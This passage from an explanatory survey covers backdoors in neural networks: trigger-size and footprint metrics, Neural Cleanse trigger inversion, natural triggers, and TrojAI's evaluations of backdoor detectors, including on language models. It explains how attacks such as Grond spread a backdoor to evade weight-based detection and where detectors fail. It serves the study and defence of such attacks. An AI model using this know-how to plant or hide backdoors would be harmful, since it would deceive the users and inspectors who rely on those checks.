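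The length trigger also has no sharp cutoff. A backdoor that revealed the model's hidden instructions, with a threshold of 64 tokens, worked 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 100% at 67. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, receive a position number for each token, and the spacing between these numbers affects the trigger as well as the number of tokens. In prompts of only 30 to 60 tokens, doubling the spacing raised the rate of the attacker's label from 24% to 82%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding the same constant to every position number changed nothing.

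A trigger of size zero may still be found. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who suspects that prompt length is the trigger can write similar prompts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour.

Even among images, a trigger's size describes only that trigger, not the model that responds to it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that many different patterns can activate the same backdoor, and they deliberately define trigger robustness without committing to a single distance.

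### Footprints inside the network

Tajalli and colleagues measured footprints in three spaces. Input space is the image itself. Feature space is the network's internal description of the image, usually the list of numbers just before the final decision. Parameter space is the weights and the components they form. The study covers ten attacks, four image datasets and three architectures: the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG16, and the image transformer ViT-Small. Its main comparison uses 76 backdoored ResNet18 models and 16 metrics, ten for input space and three for each of the other spaces.

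The $L$ distances above are input-space metrics. A typical feature-space metric is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly poisoned images separate from clean ones inside the network. The evaluator runs both groups through the backdoored model and records the internal description of each image, which for ResNet18 is 512 numbers long. A program called t-SNE then places the images on a flat map, trying to keep similar ones close together. For each image, $a$ is its average distance on the map to the other images in its own group, and $b$ is its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

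$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the evaluator averages this over all images. A poisoned image at an average distance of 2 from other poisoned images and 5 from clean ones scores $(5-2)/5 = 0.6$. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets scored 0.507. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to blend in at this level, scored 0.050 with 0.3% poisoned.

In parameter space, one metric is trigger-activated change, or TAC, which comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. The evaluator runs an image $x$ through the network, adds the trigger to get $T(x)$, runs that through as well, and compares the outputs $F_k$ of channel $k$:

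$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k(x) - F_k(T(x)) \right\|_2$$

where $D$ is the set of test images. A very high value for a few channels suggests that the backdoor runs through them. DFBA, which edits a finished network so that the backdoor uses a single channel per layer, had a maximum TAC of 413 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.9 for BadNets at 5% poisoning.

A large trigger changes the activity of any network, backdoored or not. Tajalli and colleagues therefore propose another metric, TUP, which divides a channel's TAC by its TAC in a clean model and multiplies the result by a measure of the channel's influence. They average TUP over the channels of the last convolutional layer, which dilutes the effect of a backdoor concentrated in one channel. DFBA scored 10.2 on TUP and BadNets 16.2, so the two metrics rank the attacks' footprints in opposite order.

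### Ten attacks compared

To combine metrics with different scales, the study converts each measurement into a percentile among the models trained on the same dataset, written from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. These are the averages for each attack:

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
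| Blend | faint second picture | data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | slight warping | training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | coarser colours | training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | faint second picture | data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | computed pattern | data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | computed pattern | training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
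| DFST | change of style | training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | patch | finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. No attack is best in all three.

Tajalli and colleagues then checked how far the individual metrics agree on the order of the models. The table gives the average rank correlation between metrics from each pair of spaces, calculated separately for each dataset:

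| | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.69 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Feature | | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Parameter | | | 0.50 |

Metrics agree fairly well within a space and much less across spaces. With all datasets pooled, the gap in agreement is 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62). Some of the agreement within spaces is automatic, because a few metrics are calculated from others. Excluding three of these derived metrics shrinks the gap to 0.35, but its confidence interval still excludes zero.

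The negative correlation between input and parameter space suggests a trade-off in which attacks that barely change the image leave more obvious traces in the weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say this may be because an invisible trigger changes the input so little that the network needs more influential internal features to react to it. They tested 12 attacks, most designed to be hard to see or to separate in feature space, and found that defences that examine the weights could easily weaken them. To avoid this, their own attack, Grond, repeatedly prunes the neurons most sensitive to the trigger during training, which spreads the backdoor across the network.

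The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the study's title implies. The confidence interval for the pooled correlation between input and parameter metrics runs from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. Averaging the metrics in each space first makes the pattern look much stronger, with a rank correlation of about −0.75 between the input and parameter columns for the ten attacks. But researchers designed several of these attacks to shrink one footprint, so the sample can't show that every backdoor must make this trade-off. Grond is below the middle of the scale in all three spaces.

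The order of the attacks also depends on the architecture. When eight attacks on CIFAR-10 are ranked by their feature-space footprints, about 24 of the 28 pairs of attacks are in the same order on ResNet18 and VGG16, but only about 19 are in the same order on ResNet18 and ViT-Small, where chance would give 14. The corresponding values of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, are 0.73 and 0.35.

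### Failed attacks look well hidden

Part of the disagreement with ViT-Small comes from attacks that didn't work on it. WaNet's ASR fell from 98.5% on ResNet18 to 22.1% on ViT-Small, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. BppAttack had the smallest feature-space footprint of any attack on ViT-Small because there was hardly any backdoor to detect.

The same thing can happen within one architecture. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, reducing BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered its TAC from 59.2 to 0.39, the smallest value in the study, but also lowered its ASR from 73.6% to 1.0%. A table that listed only TAC would rank this failed attack as the best-hidden backdoor.

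Tajalli and colleagues repeated their comparison without the 15 models whose ASR was below 60%, and again without the 25 below 80%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints in their spaces. But the stricter filter left only one Adap-Patch model and one Grond model, so the researchers retrained both attacks 14 more times. On two of the three feature-space metrics, Adap-Patch had a smaller footprint in every run than any of the 28 models backdoored with four other attacks. The same was true of Grond on two of the three parameter-space metrics. On the third metric in each space, the values overlapped.

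### The case for a single score

Tajalli and colleagues decline to use these results to rank the attacks by how well they are hidden, mainly because the metrics do not all estimate the same quantity. The attackers also have different levels of access. Five only poison data, four control the training, and DFBA's edits a finished model. An attacker with more access can hide things that the others cannot. Tajalli and colleagues add that attackers could optimise against any fixed set of metrics.

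There is still a reasonable argument for an aggregate based on the worst footprint. An inspector who can examine images, features and weights needs only one obvious trace to find the backdoor, so an attack is only as well hidden as its largest footprint. By this rule Grond comes first with 0.42, ahead of Adap-Patch with 0.57, and it stays first when the failed attacks are left out. (Two of Grond's four developers, Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek, are also authors of the footprint study.)

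The rest of the ranking depends heavily on the rule. Blend ranks third by its worst footprint but seventh by its average. The percentiles also depend on which attacks are in the study, so adding an attack could change every score. A score that includes the weights isn't useful to an inspector who sees only the images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, propose a different aggregate, based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They estimate how much the network's last hidden layer reveals about the input, and how much it reveals about the network's own prediction. At several stages of training, they compare the attacker's target class with the average of the other classes. The stealth score is the average difference

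$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2|E||K|}\sum_{e \in E}\sum_{k \in K}\left(\Delta^{(e,k)}_{\text{input}} + \Delta^{(e,k)}_{\text{prediction}}\right)$$

where $E$ is the set of training stages and $K$ contains three groups of images from the target class: the clean ones, the poisoned ones and both together. A lower score means that the poisoned class behaves more like the others, so the backdoor is better hidden.

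On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the visible BadNets patch had the best stealth score, 0.28, and FTrojan, whose trigger people can't see, had the worst, 0.55. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network absorbs a simple, obvious patch more smoothly than a subtle trigger. That fits the idea of a trade-off, but it conflicts with the footprint study on which backdoors are well hidden inside the network. BadNets has a much better stealth score than Adap-Blend (0.28 against 0.47) but a much larger feature-space footprint (0.70 against 0.34). The stealth ranking also changed when the researchers poisoned less of the data. A clean-label attack that came fifth of six in the main experiment then came first of four.

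### Scoring models instead of attacks

All these scores rank attacks, but a person choosing between two networks needs a score for each network. An evaluator can plant the same backdoor, with a known trigger, in both networks and compare the traces it leaves. BadNets had an ASR of 100% on both ResNet18 and ViT-Small, so a failed attack doesn't distort this comparison. Its silhouette score was 0.507 on ResNet18 and 0.263 on ViT-Small, which suggests that the backdoor is better hidden in the transformer. But a second feature-space metric, which measures how far the trigger shifts the internal descriptions along the directions that matter for classification, was 2.01 on ResNet18 and 2.72 on ViT-Small, which suggests the opposite. Some of this may only reflect the different scales on which the two networks represent images. The study doesn't compare these two networks in parameter space, because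 it defines its parameter-space metrics for the channels of convolutional networks.

It is also unclear whether a buyer should prefer a small footprint. It can mean that the network resisted the backdoor, which is good, or that a working backdoor is well hidden, which is bad. The evaluator has to check the ASR to tell which is true.

For a downloaded network of unknown history, the evaluator can't compute most of these numbers at all. Of the 16 metrics, 15 require the trigger or the poisoned training images. The exception is UCLC, also from Zheng and colleagues, which uses only the weights. It is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can react to a small change in the input. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, it is

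$$\|w_k\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W_i)$$

where $\sigma(W_i)$ is the most that layer $i$ can magnify a difference between two inputs and $\|w_k\|$ is the same quantity for the channel's own weights. If two earlier layers can magnify a difference by 1.5 and 2, and the channel by 2, the limit is 6. Zheng and colleagues found that channels with a high TAC usually have an unusually high UCLC too, and they use this to decide which channels of a suspect network to prune.

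UCLC works much less well for comparing networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet18 had a UCLC of 6.09, and the 19 backdoored ones ranged from 3.18 to 17.8. Four of the 19 had a lower value than the clean network, and the two lowest were both Grond models, so a buyer who chose the lowest value would get a backdoored network. The metric is also noisy. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks from different random starting points, UCLC typically varied by about 17%, or one unit at the clean network's value. Eight of the backdoored networks are within one unit of that value. The four attacks' rankings by UCLC were almost unrelated from one set of runs to another (average Kendall's tau of −0.07). The buyer would have to find a trigger before using any of the other 15 metrics.

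## Do clean models have triggers too?

A buyer who does not know the trigger can search for one to reveal a backdoor. In this technique, called trigger inversion, a program looks for an input pattern that forces a target behaviour. One early method, still in use, comes from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues. It needs only the finished classifier and some correctly labelled images, so a buyer could run it on a downloaded model. But such searches also find working triggers in models that nobody has tampered with.

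### How Neural Cleanse works

If a small sticker makes a model classify every image as a speed-limit sign, making it predict any other class should take a larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict each class and checks whether any of these patterns is suspiciously small.

The program describes a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

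$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the colour $c$. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. To force class $y_t$, the program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\left(y_t, f(x')\right) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

over the clean images. The first term measures how far the classifier $f$ is from answering $y_t$. The sum is the $L_1$ norm of the mask, so the second term penalises large triggers. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, to keep the trigger working on more than 99% of images.

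This produces one norm for each class. The anomaly index then measures how unusual each norm is:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{norm} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the norms from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. The program flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

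Suppose a classifier with ten classes has norms of 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 79, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and their median is 4. The first class has an index of $79/(1.4826 \times 4) \approx 13.3$. The next highest index is 1.9, for the class with a norm of 110, so the program flags only the first class.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean versions stayed below 2. In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 people, however, the program also flagged 23 people who were not the attacker's target. The threshold is the same however many classes a model has. If the norms followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall more than 2 units below the median by chance. The clean face recogniser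 had none, so real norms don't follow that curve closely. Wang and colleagues see little harm in flagging these 23 labels, because they are easier to force than the others and a user may want the warning.

An outlier test also works only if most classes are clean. On traffic signs, the program could no longer reliably identify the backdoors once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one. It also failed when a single trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because forcing images into the target class then took as large a change as forcing them into a clean class.

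### The smallest trigger as a security score

The anomaly index is a poor way to compare two networks, because it compares each class only with the other classes in the same network. Suppose a second network has norms of 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 22. No index exceeds 1.4, so the network passes, yet every class is about as easy to force as the backdoored class in the first example.

The size of the smallest trigger is a more natural score, and it would rank the second network as slightly less secure than the first. *DECK* (2022) instead uses class distance, which is the size of the smallest trigger that turns one class into another, averaged over all pairs of classes. Retraining ordinary models to resist such triggers raised the average distance from 26.24 to 44.64 and reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%. Three methods designed to remove planted backdoors raised the distance by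 less than 2%. However, an average can hide a single weak class. The first network above has a mean norm of 92 despite its backdoor, so it would score higher than a clean network with a mean of 90.

Both scores depend on how well the search works. A search may not find the smallest trigger, so the size of the one it finds is only an upper limit on the smallest trigger's size. A high score can mean that the network is hard to fool or that the search worked poorly.

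In one of Wang and colleagues' face recognisers, the planted trigger had a norm of 3,481, but the search found one with a norm of 311, in a different part of the image, that worked just as well. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), by contrast, Neural Cleanse missed a small planted trigger, made up of three patches that cover about 1.5% of the image. It found triggers that worked almost every time, but even for the most suspicious classes they covered about 53% of the pixels. When the researchers limited the search to 2% of the image, it found nothing that worked. Someone who relied on either of these two results would have concluded that no small trigger existed.

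*Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. Papers also run the search differently, so two reported Neural Cleanse results may come from quite different procedures. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, takes at most 300 steps per class, keeps $\lambda$ fixed at 0.02, stops early once the classifier is 99% confident and adds a penalty for ragged masks.

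For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to use the same images, classes, required success rate and computing budget for both networks, and keep the best result for each from several random starts. Even then, the score would apply to only one kind of trigger. *UNICORN* (2023) explains that methods of this type assume a small, fixed pattern of pixels, which excludes triggers made by filtering or warping the image. *BEAGLE* (2023) found that an inversion method that works for one attack may fail for another.

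### Triggers that nobody planted

*Pick your Poison* reports that Neural Cleanse, run on a CIFAR-10 model, found a nearly perfect trigger for "airplane", a class that nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an airplane. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from ImageNet, where adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify the picture as "tennis ball".

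The most systematic study comes from a group based mainly at Purdue University. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor without saying where it came from. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and if a single rule for altering inputs makes it give a chosen wrong answer on most of them, without changing what a person would see. Since nobody can put human perception into a formula, they replace the last condition with a distance:

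$$\rho\left(h(g(x)), h(x)\right) \leq \delta$$

Here $g$ adds the trigger, $h$ converts the image into whatever form the evaluator wants to measure, $\rho$ is a distance and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed. $g$ can add a different pattern to each image, as some planted backdoors do.

By this definition, 20 known attacks fall into four classes for images and three for text. The image attacks limit the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the overall pixel change ($L_2$), the largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$), or the change in features such as style. The text attacks alter characters, words or sentence structure.

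Tao and colleagues then searched 54 ordinary models for natural versions of these attacks. They downloaded 20 ImageNet classifiers from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 text classifiers from public repositories. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

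Some of these triggers were very small. In a clean ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign one class to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. The single word "tomatoes" made a clean film-review classifier misclassify about 90% of reviews.

The table shows the highest success rate found for each type of trigger, in percent, for two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers and the average across all 20. A model that guessed at random would give the target label 10% of the time.

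| Limit on | Natural trigger | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 (0.75) | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | Patch | 95.0 | 78.2 | 88.3 |
| | Patch that changes and moves | 89.9 | 63.2 | 83.6 |
| | Pattern computed for each image | 50.0 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| | Half of another image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Overall pixel change | Slight warping | 18.9 | 39.5 | 31.5 |
| | Invisible pattern | 94.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
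| Largest pixel change | Blended picture | 61.3 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| | Reflection | 70.4 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| | Fence-like stripes | 51.2 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Change in features | Colour filter | 84.1 | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| | Style | 96.8 | 91.8 | 89.8 |

Nobody planted a backdoor in either network, so the two are tied if only planted backdoors count. If natural ones count, MobileNetV2 is more secure against patches and ResNet18 against blended pictures. The ranking therefore depends on the type of trigger, as it does with planted backdoors.

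The total of 315 depends on what counts as a backdoor. It includes cases where half of an image is replaced with part of another class. This almost always changes the model's answer, which Tao and colleagues say is unsurprising. Many people would hesitate to call it a backdoor, since half of the image really does show the other class. The total also depends on the scanner and how thoroughly it searches. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, and two other scanners found 53 and 65, all of them patches.

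The natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. When Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random samples of 80% of CIFAR-10, patches found on one model worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. An attacker could therefore find a trigger on a similar model of their own and use it against a model they had never seen.

### How strong are natural triggers?

Other experiments have found natural triggers to be weaker than planted ones. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that act as triggers in models that work with program code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. They trained UniXcoder to spot defective code, and the names they found reversed its verdict on 62% of samples in one direction and 74% in the other. For CodeT5 on the same task, the figures were 3% and 10%. Planted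 triggers worked nearly every time on this task. In tasks where a model writes a summary or a repair, most rates for natural triggers were below 10%.

Chen and colleagues argue that these names differ from universal adversarial perturbations, which are artificial patterns computed to fool a model on many inputs at once. In their view, a natural trigger reflects something the model learned from its training data. This explanation fits one example well, in which changing a variable's name from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in a search for code that reads credentials from a file. It is less convincing for the name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", which made a model classify defective code as safe. "Token" appears in only two samples of the dataset and "Choice" in none, so a trigger like this is hard to tell apart from an adversarial pattern.

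The TrojAI programme had a practical reason to study natural triggers, because they can make a detector flag a clean model as backdoored. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the programme's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one model, two classes of traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and a scanner found a "trigger" that looked like that symbol. The scanner also raised more false alarms when it allowed larger triggers. At a limit of 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted polygon, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

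TrojAI's evaluators later looked for clean test models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misclassified as backdoored. In the nine rounds they analysed, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models, but in the second round only 2 of 72. Many of the natural triggers that led one scanner to misclassify a clean model evidently did not have that effect on the others.

The evaluators also tested whether clean models had patches that worked as well as planted triggers. They used the traffic-sign models from the eleventh round and computed patches in three sizes, placing them on the sign or in the background. They applied the same rain, fog and other effects as in the training images, and repeated each search from five random starts. Large patches in the background worked on clean and backdoored models alike, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign.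 Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time.

The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. Some worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, but many of these reproduced the planted trigger. Once the evaluators removed patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, clean and backdoored models looked much the same. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that the planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack and that natural ones had not distorted the programme's results.

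This is less alarming than the 88% average for patches in the Purdue study, but the TrojAI test was harder. Its patches had to survive simulated weather, and some of its models were trained to resist adversarial patterns. Tao and colleagues also reported the best result over several target classes. A natural trigger that works on a fixed digital image may fail on a real road sign, so the rate depends on what the attacker can do to the input.

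The evaluators also proposed a score for natural weaknesses that need no patch. It asks whether a model makes more errors on one class when some irrelevant condition changes, such as the time of day. If the error rates under two conditions are $p$ and $p'$, measured on $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the overall rate, the score is

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

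The model's overall score is the largest value over all classes and conditions. In a model that classifies satellite images, errors on military facilities differed between pictures taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and those taken at other times, with a score of −14.3. But $S$ measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. Error rates of 33% and 30% give a score of about 1.4 with 1,000 images in each group and 4.6 with 10,000. The evaluators also tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which inflates the score. Comparing models would need the same images and list of conditions for each.

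There is much less evidence for large language models. TrojAI researchers set out to study natural backdoors in them, but their experiments used planted ones. They measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token, in versions of Gemma-2 with planted trigger words. Over five prompts for each trigger, a model gave its own trigger more attention than a clean model did. This may help to explain how planted triggers work, but it doesn't show how common natural ones are. A search for natural triggers also has to define what counts as one. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search must exclude words that naturally go with the target response. For example, the word "dreadful" should make a model judge a review as negative, so it isn't evidence of a fault when it does.

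### Should a natural backdoor count?

The main argument for counting natural backdoors is that they can do the same damage as planted ones. A car that misreads a sign endangers its driver whether or not someone planted the weakness. Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to flaws in ordinary software, which engineers fix whether someone introduced them deliberately or by mistake. Developers can also reduce natural backdoors. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model against patch triggers lowered the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and the model's accuracy by two points, although triggers made from half of another image still worked every time.

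Wang and colleagues take the opposite view and define a backdoor as something that someone trains into the model, whereas an adversarial attack can succeed without changing the model. Counting natural triggers as backdoors would make it nearly useless to ask whether a model has one, since the answer would be the same for all 54 models in the Purdue study. It would also hide the fact that someone had interfered. A planted trigger is evidence about the supplier, who may have added other backdoors that the search cannot find. The attacker also knows a planted trigger from the start, but has to search for a natural one.

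Liu, Shen and colleagues also say that users should reject a tampered model but can often keep one with natural weaknesses and add safeguards. They try to tell these cases apart by checking whether a trigger uses the same internal features that distinguish the two classes. The symbol on the blue octagon does, so they count it as natural. The check removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but increased the number of missed planted backdoors by up to 30%.

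No method can distinguish planted triggers from natural features in every case. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels correct. Someone could have produced a similar dataset innocently by photographing cats in hats, and a model trained on it would have the same weakness. The researchers conclude that without further assumptions the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial". If a weakness counts as a backdoor only when someone planted it, then whether a model has a backdoor depends on its history as well as its weights, and one of two identical models could be backdoored while the other is not.

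The choice of definition can determine which of two models counts as safer. Suppose network A is clean but has a natural patch trigger that covers 0.9% of the image. The supplier of network B planted a trigger that covers 4.6%, but also trained B to resist patches, so its smallest natural trigger covers 6%. All three triggers work equally well.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | None | 4.6% of the image |
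| Smallest natural trigger | 0.9% | 6% |
| Safer if only planted backdoors count | Yes | No |
| Safer by smallest trigger of any origin | No | Yes |

A user who worries that strangers will fool the model with stickers has some reason to prefer B, since fooling it takes a patch about five times as large as fooling A does, but a user who worries about tampering by the supplier should prefer A. A single score for planted and natural triggers would hide this trade-off. Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that developers publish a measure of natural backdoors with each model, so that buyers can consider it separately from any evidence of tampering.

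## What does a clean scan say about a model?

A buyer who wants evidence of tampering can run a detector, a program that examines a finished model and estimates how likely it is to contain a planted backdoor. A detector is different from a malware scan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file is code that runs when someone loads the file, whereas a backdoor is behaviour stored in the weights. A model can therefore pass a malware scan and still have a backdoor.

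### How TrojAI scored detectors

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. In each round, research teams received labelled models, used them to build a detector and submitted it as a self-contained program. NIST then ran the detector on hidden test models, using its own machines with no internet connection.

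This sequestered testing kept the teams from inspecting the test models by hand. But they could submit a new version of a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so they could adapt it to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept a third set of models, the holdout set, to check for this.

A detector gives each model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor. At first the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average over all models of

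$$-\left[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 costs 2.3, an answer of 0.999 costs 6.9, and an answer of exactly 1 costs infinitely much. All three are the same mistake if the user treats anything above 0.5 as a backdoor. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones, which improved their scores without making them any better at telling the models apart.

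The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoored model has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Halving every score would change the cross-entropy but not the ROC-AUC.

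In one malware round, a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97. It ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities were worse than assigning 0.5 to every model.

ROC-AUC is less useful to someone checking a single model, who needs a threshold above which to reject it and needs to know how often clean models exceed that threshold. Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can catch very different numbers of backdoors at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

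Any such score also depends on which models were used in the test. NIST warns in its guide to the TrojAI leaderboard that the results apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Reading the weights

Most TrojAI detectors used either trigger inversion, described in the previous section, or weight analysis, which examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. For each layer, a program calculates simple statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and often the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Researchers train an ordinary classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored.

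This can work very well. One detector of this kind had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in the malware round above. It usually checked all the models in a round in less than an hour.

Comparing weights directly is harder, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this difference. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers of traffic signs, all trained from random starting points. But sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on a set of ResNets from a TrojAI round whose models typically began from pretrained networks. Networks that share a starting point probably already have their neurons in matching order, so sorting only discards information. Which method works better depends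 on how the model's training began, which a buyer may not know.

Model size is a more serious problem. A backdoor in a small network requires fairly large changes to individual weights, but in a large network many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, with each too small to stand out from normal variation. A larger network also has more statistics to compare, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, and these are expensive to make. One of TrojAI's language-model rounds had only 12 training models. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models, and that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach as models grew. Khilar cites other researchers' weight-based detector, which had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

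### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's test models mostly had strong backdoors, because the evaluators left out models whose backdoors didn't work reliably. They later used some of these rejected models to test whether detectors could also catch weaker backdoors.

In a round on question answering, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 to be accepted, on a measure of how closely its triggered answers matched the attacker's. Most rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators reran every detector submitted up to March 2024, the median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Scores did not fall noticeably more for detectors that did well on strong backdoors than for the others.

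The results were much worse in a language-model round where models were accepted only if every trigger had an ASR above 95%. The evaluators ran each team's best detector on 12 rejected models in which all triggers fell below that level. Four detectors had achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the original round, but their results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

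Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely. The original test set also had only 12 models, so the perfect scores were weaker evidence than they seemed. If six of the 12 were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

### Unfamiliar training settings

Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfit, learning peculiarities of the models in one round that didn't carry over to others. Many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the models' accuracy, the kind of trigger and the amount of noise. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, but the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

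Even the layout of the poisoned examples can affect how well a backdoor is detected. In one language-model round, the evaluators trained simple classifiers to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the classifiers' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned examples put the attacker's text right after the trigger, but 0.865 when they put it at a random later point.

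An attacker chooses most of these settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested what happens when the attacker varies how intensely a model trains on the poison. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor in three ways:

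| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (the usual settings) | 3% | 0.00001 | when ASR reached 70% |
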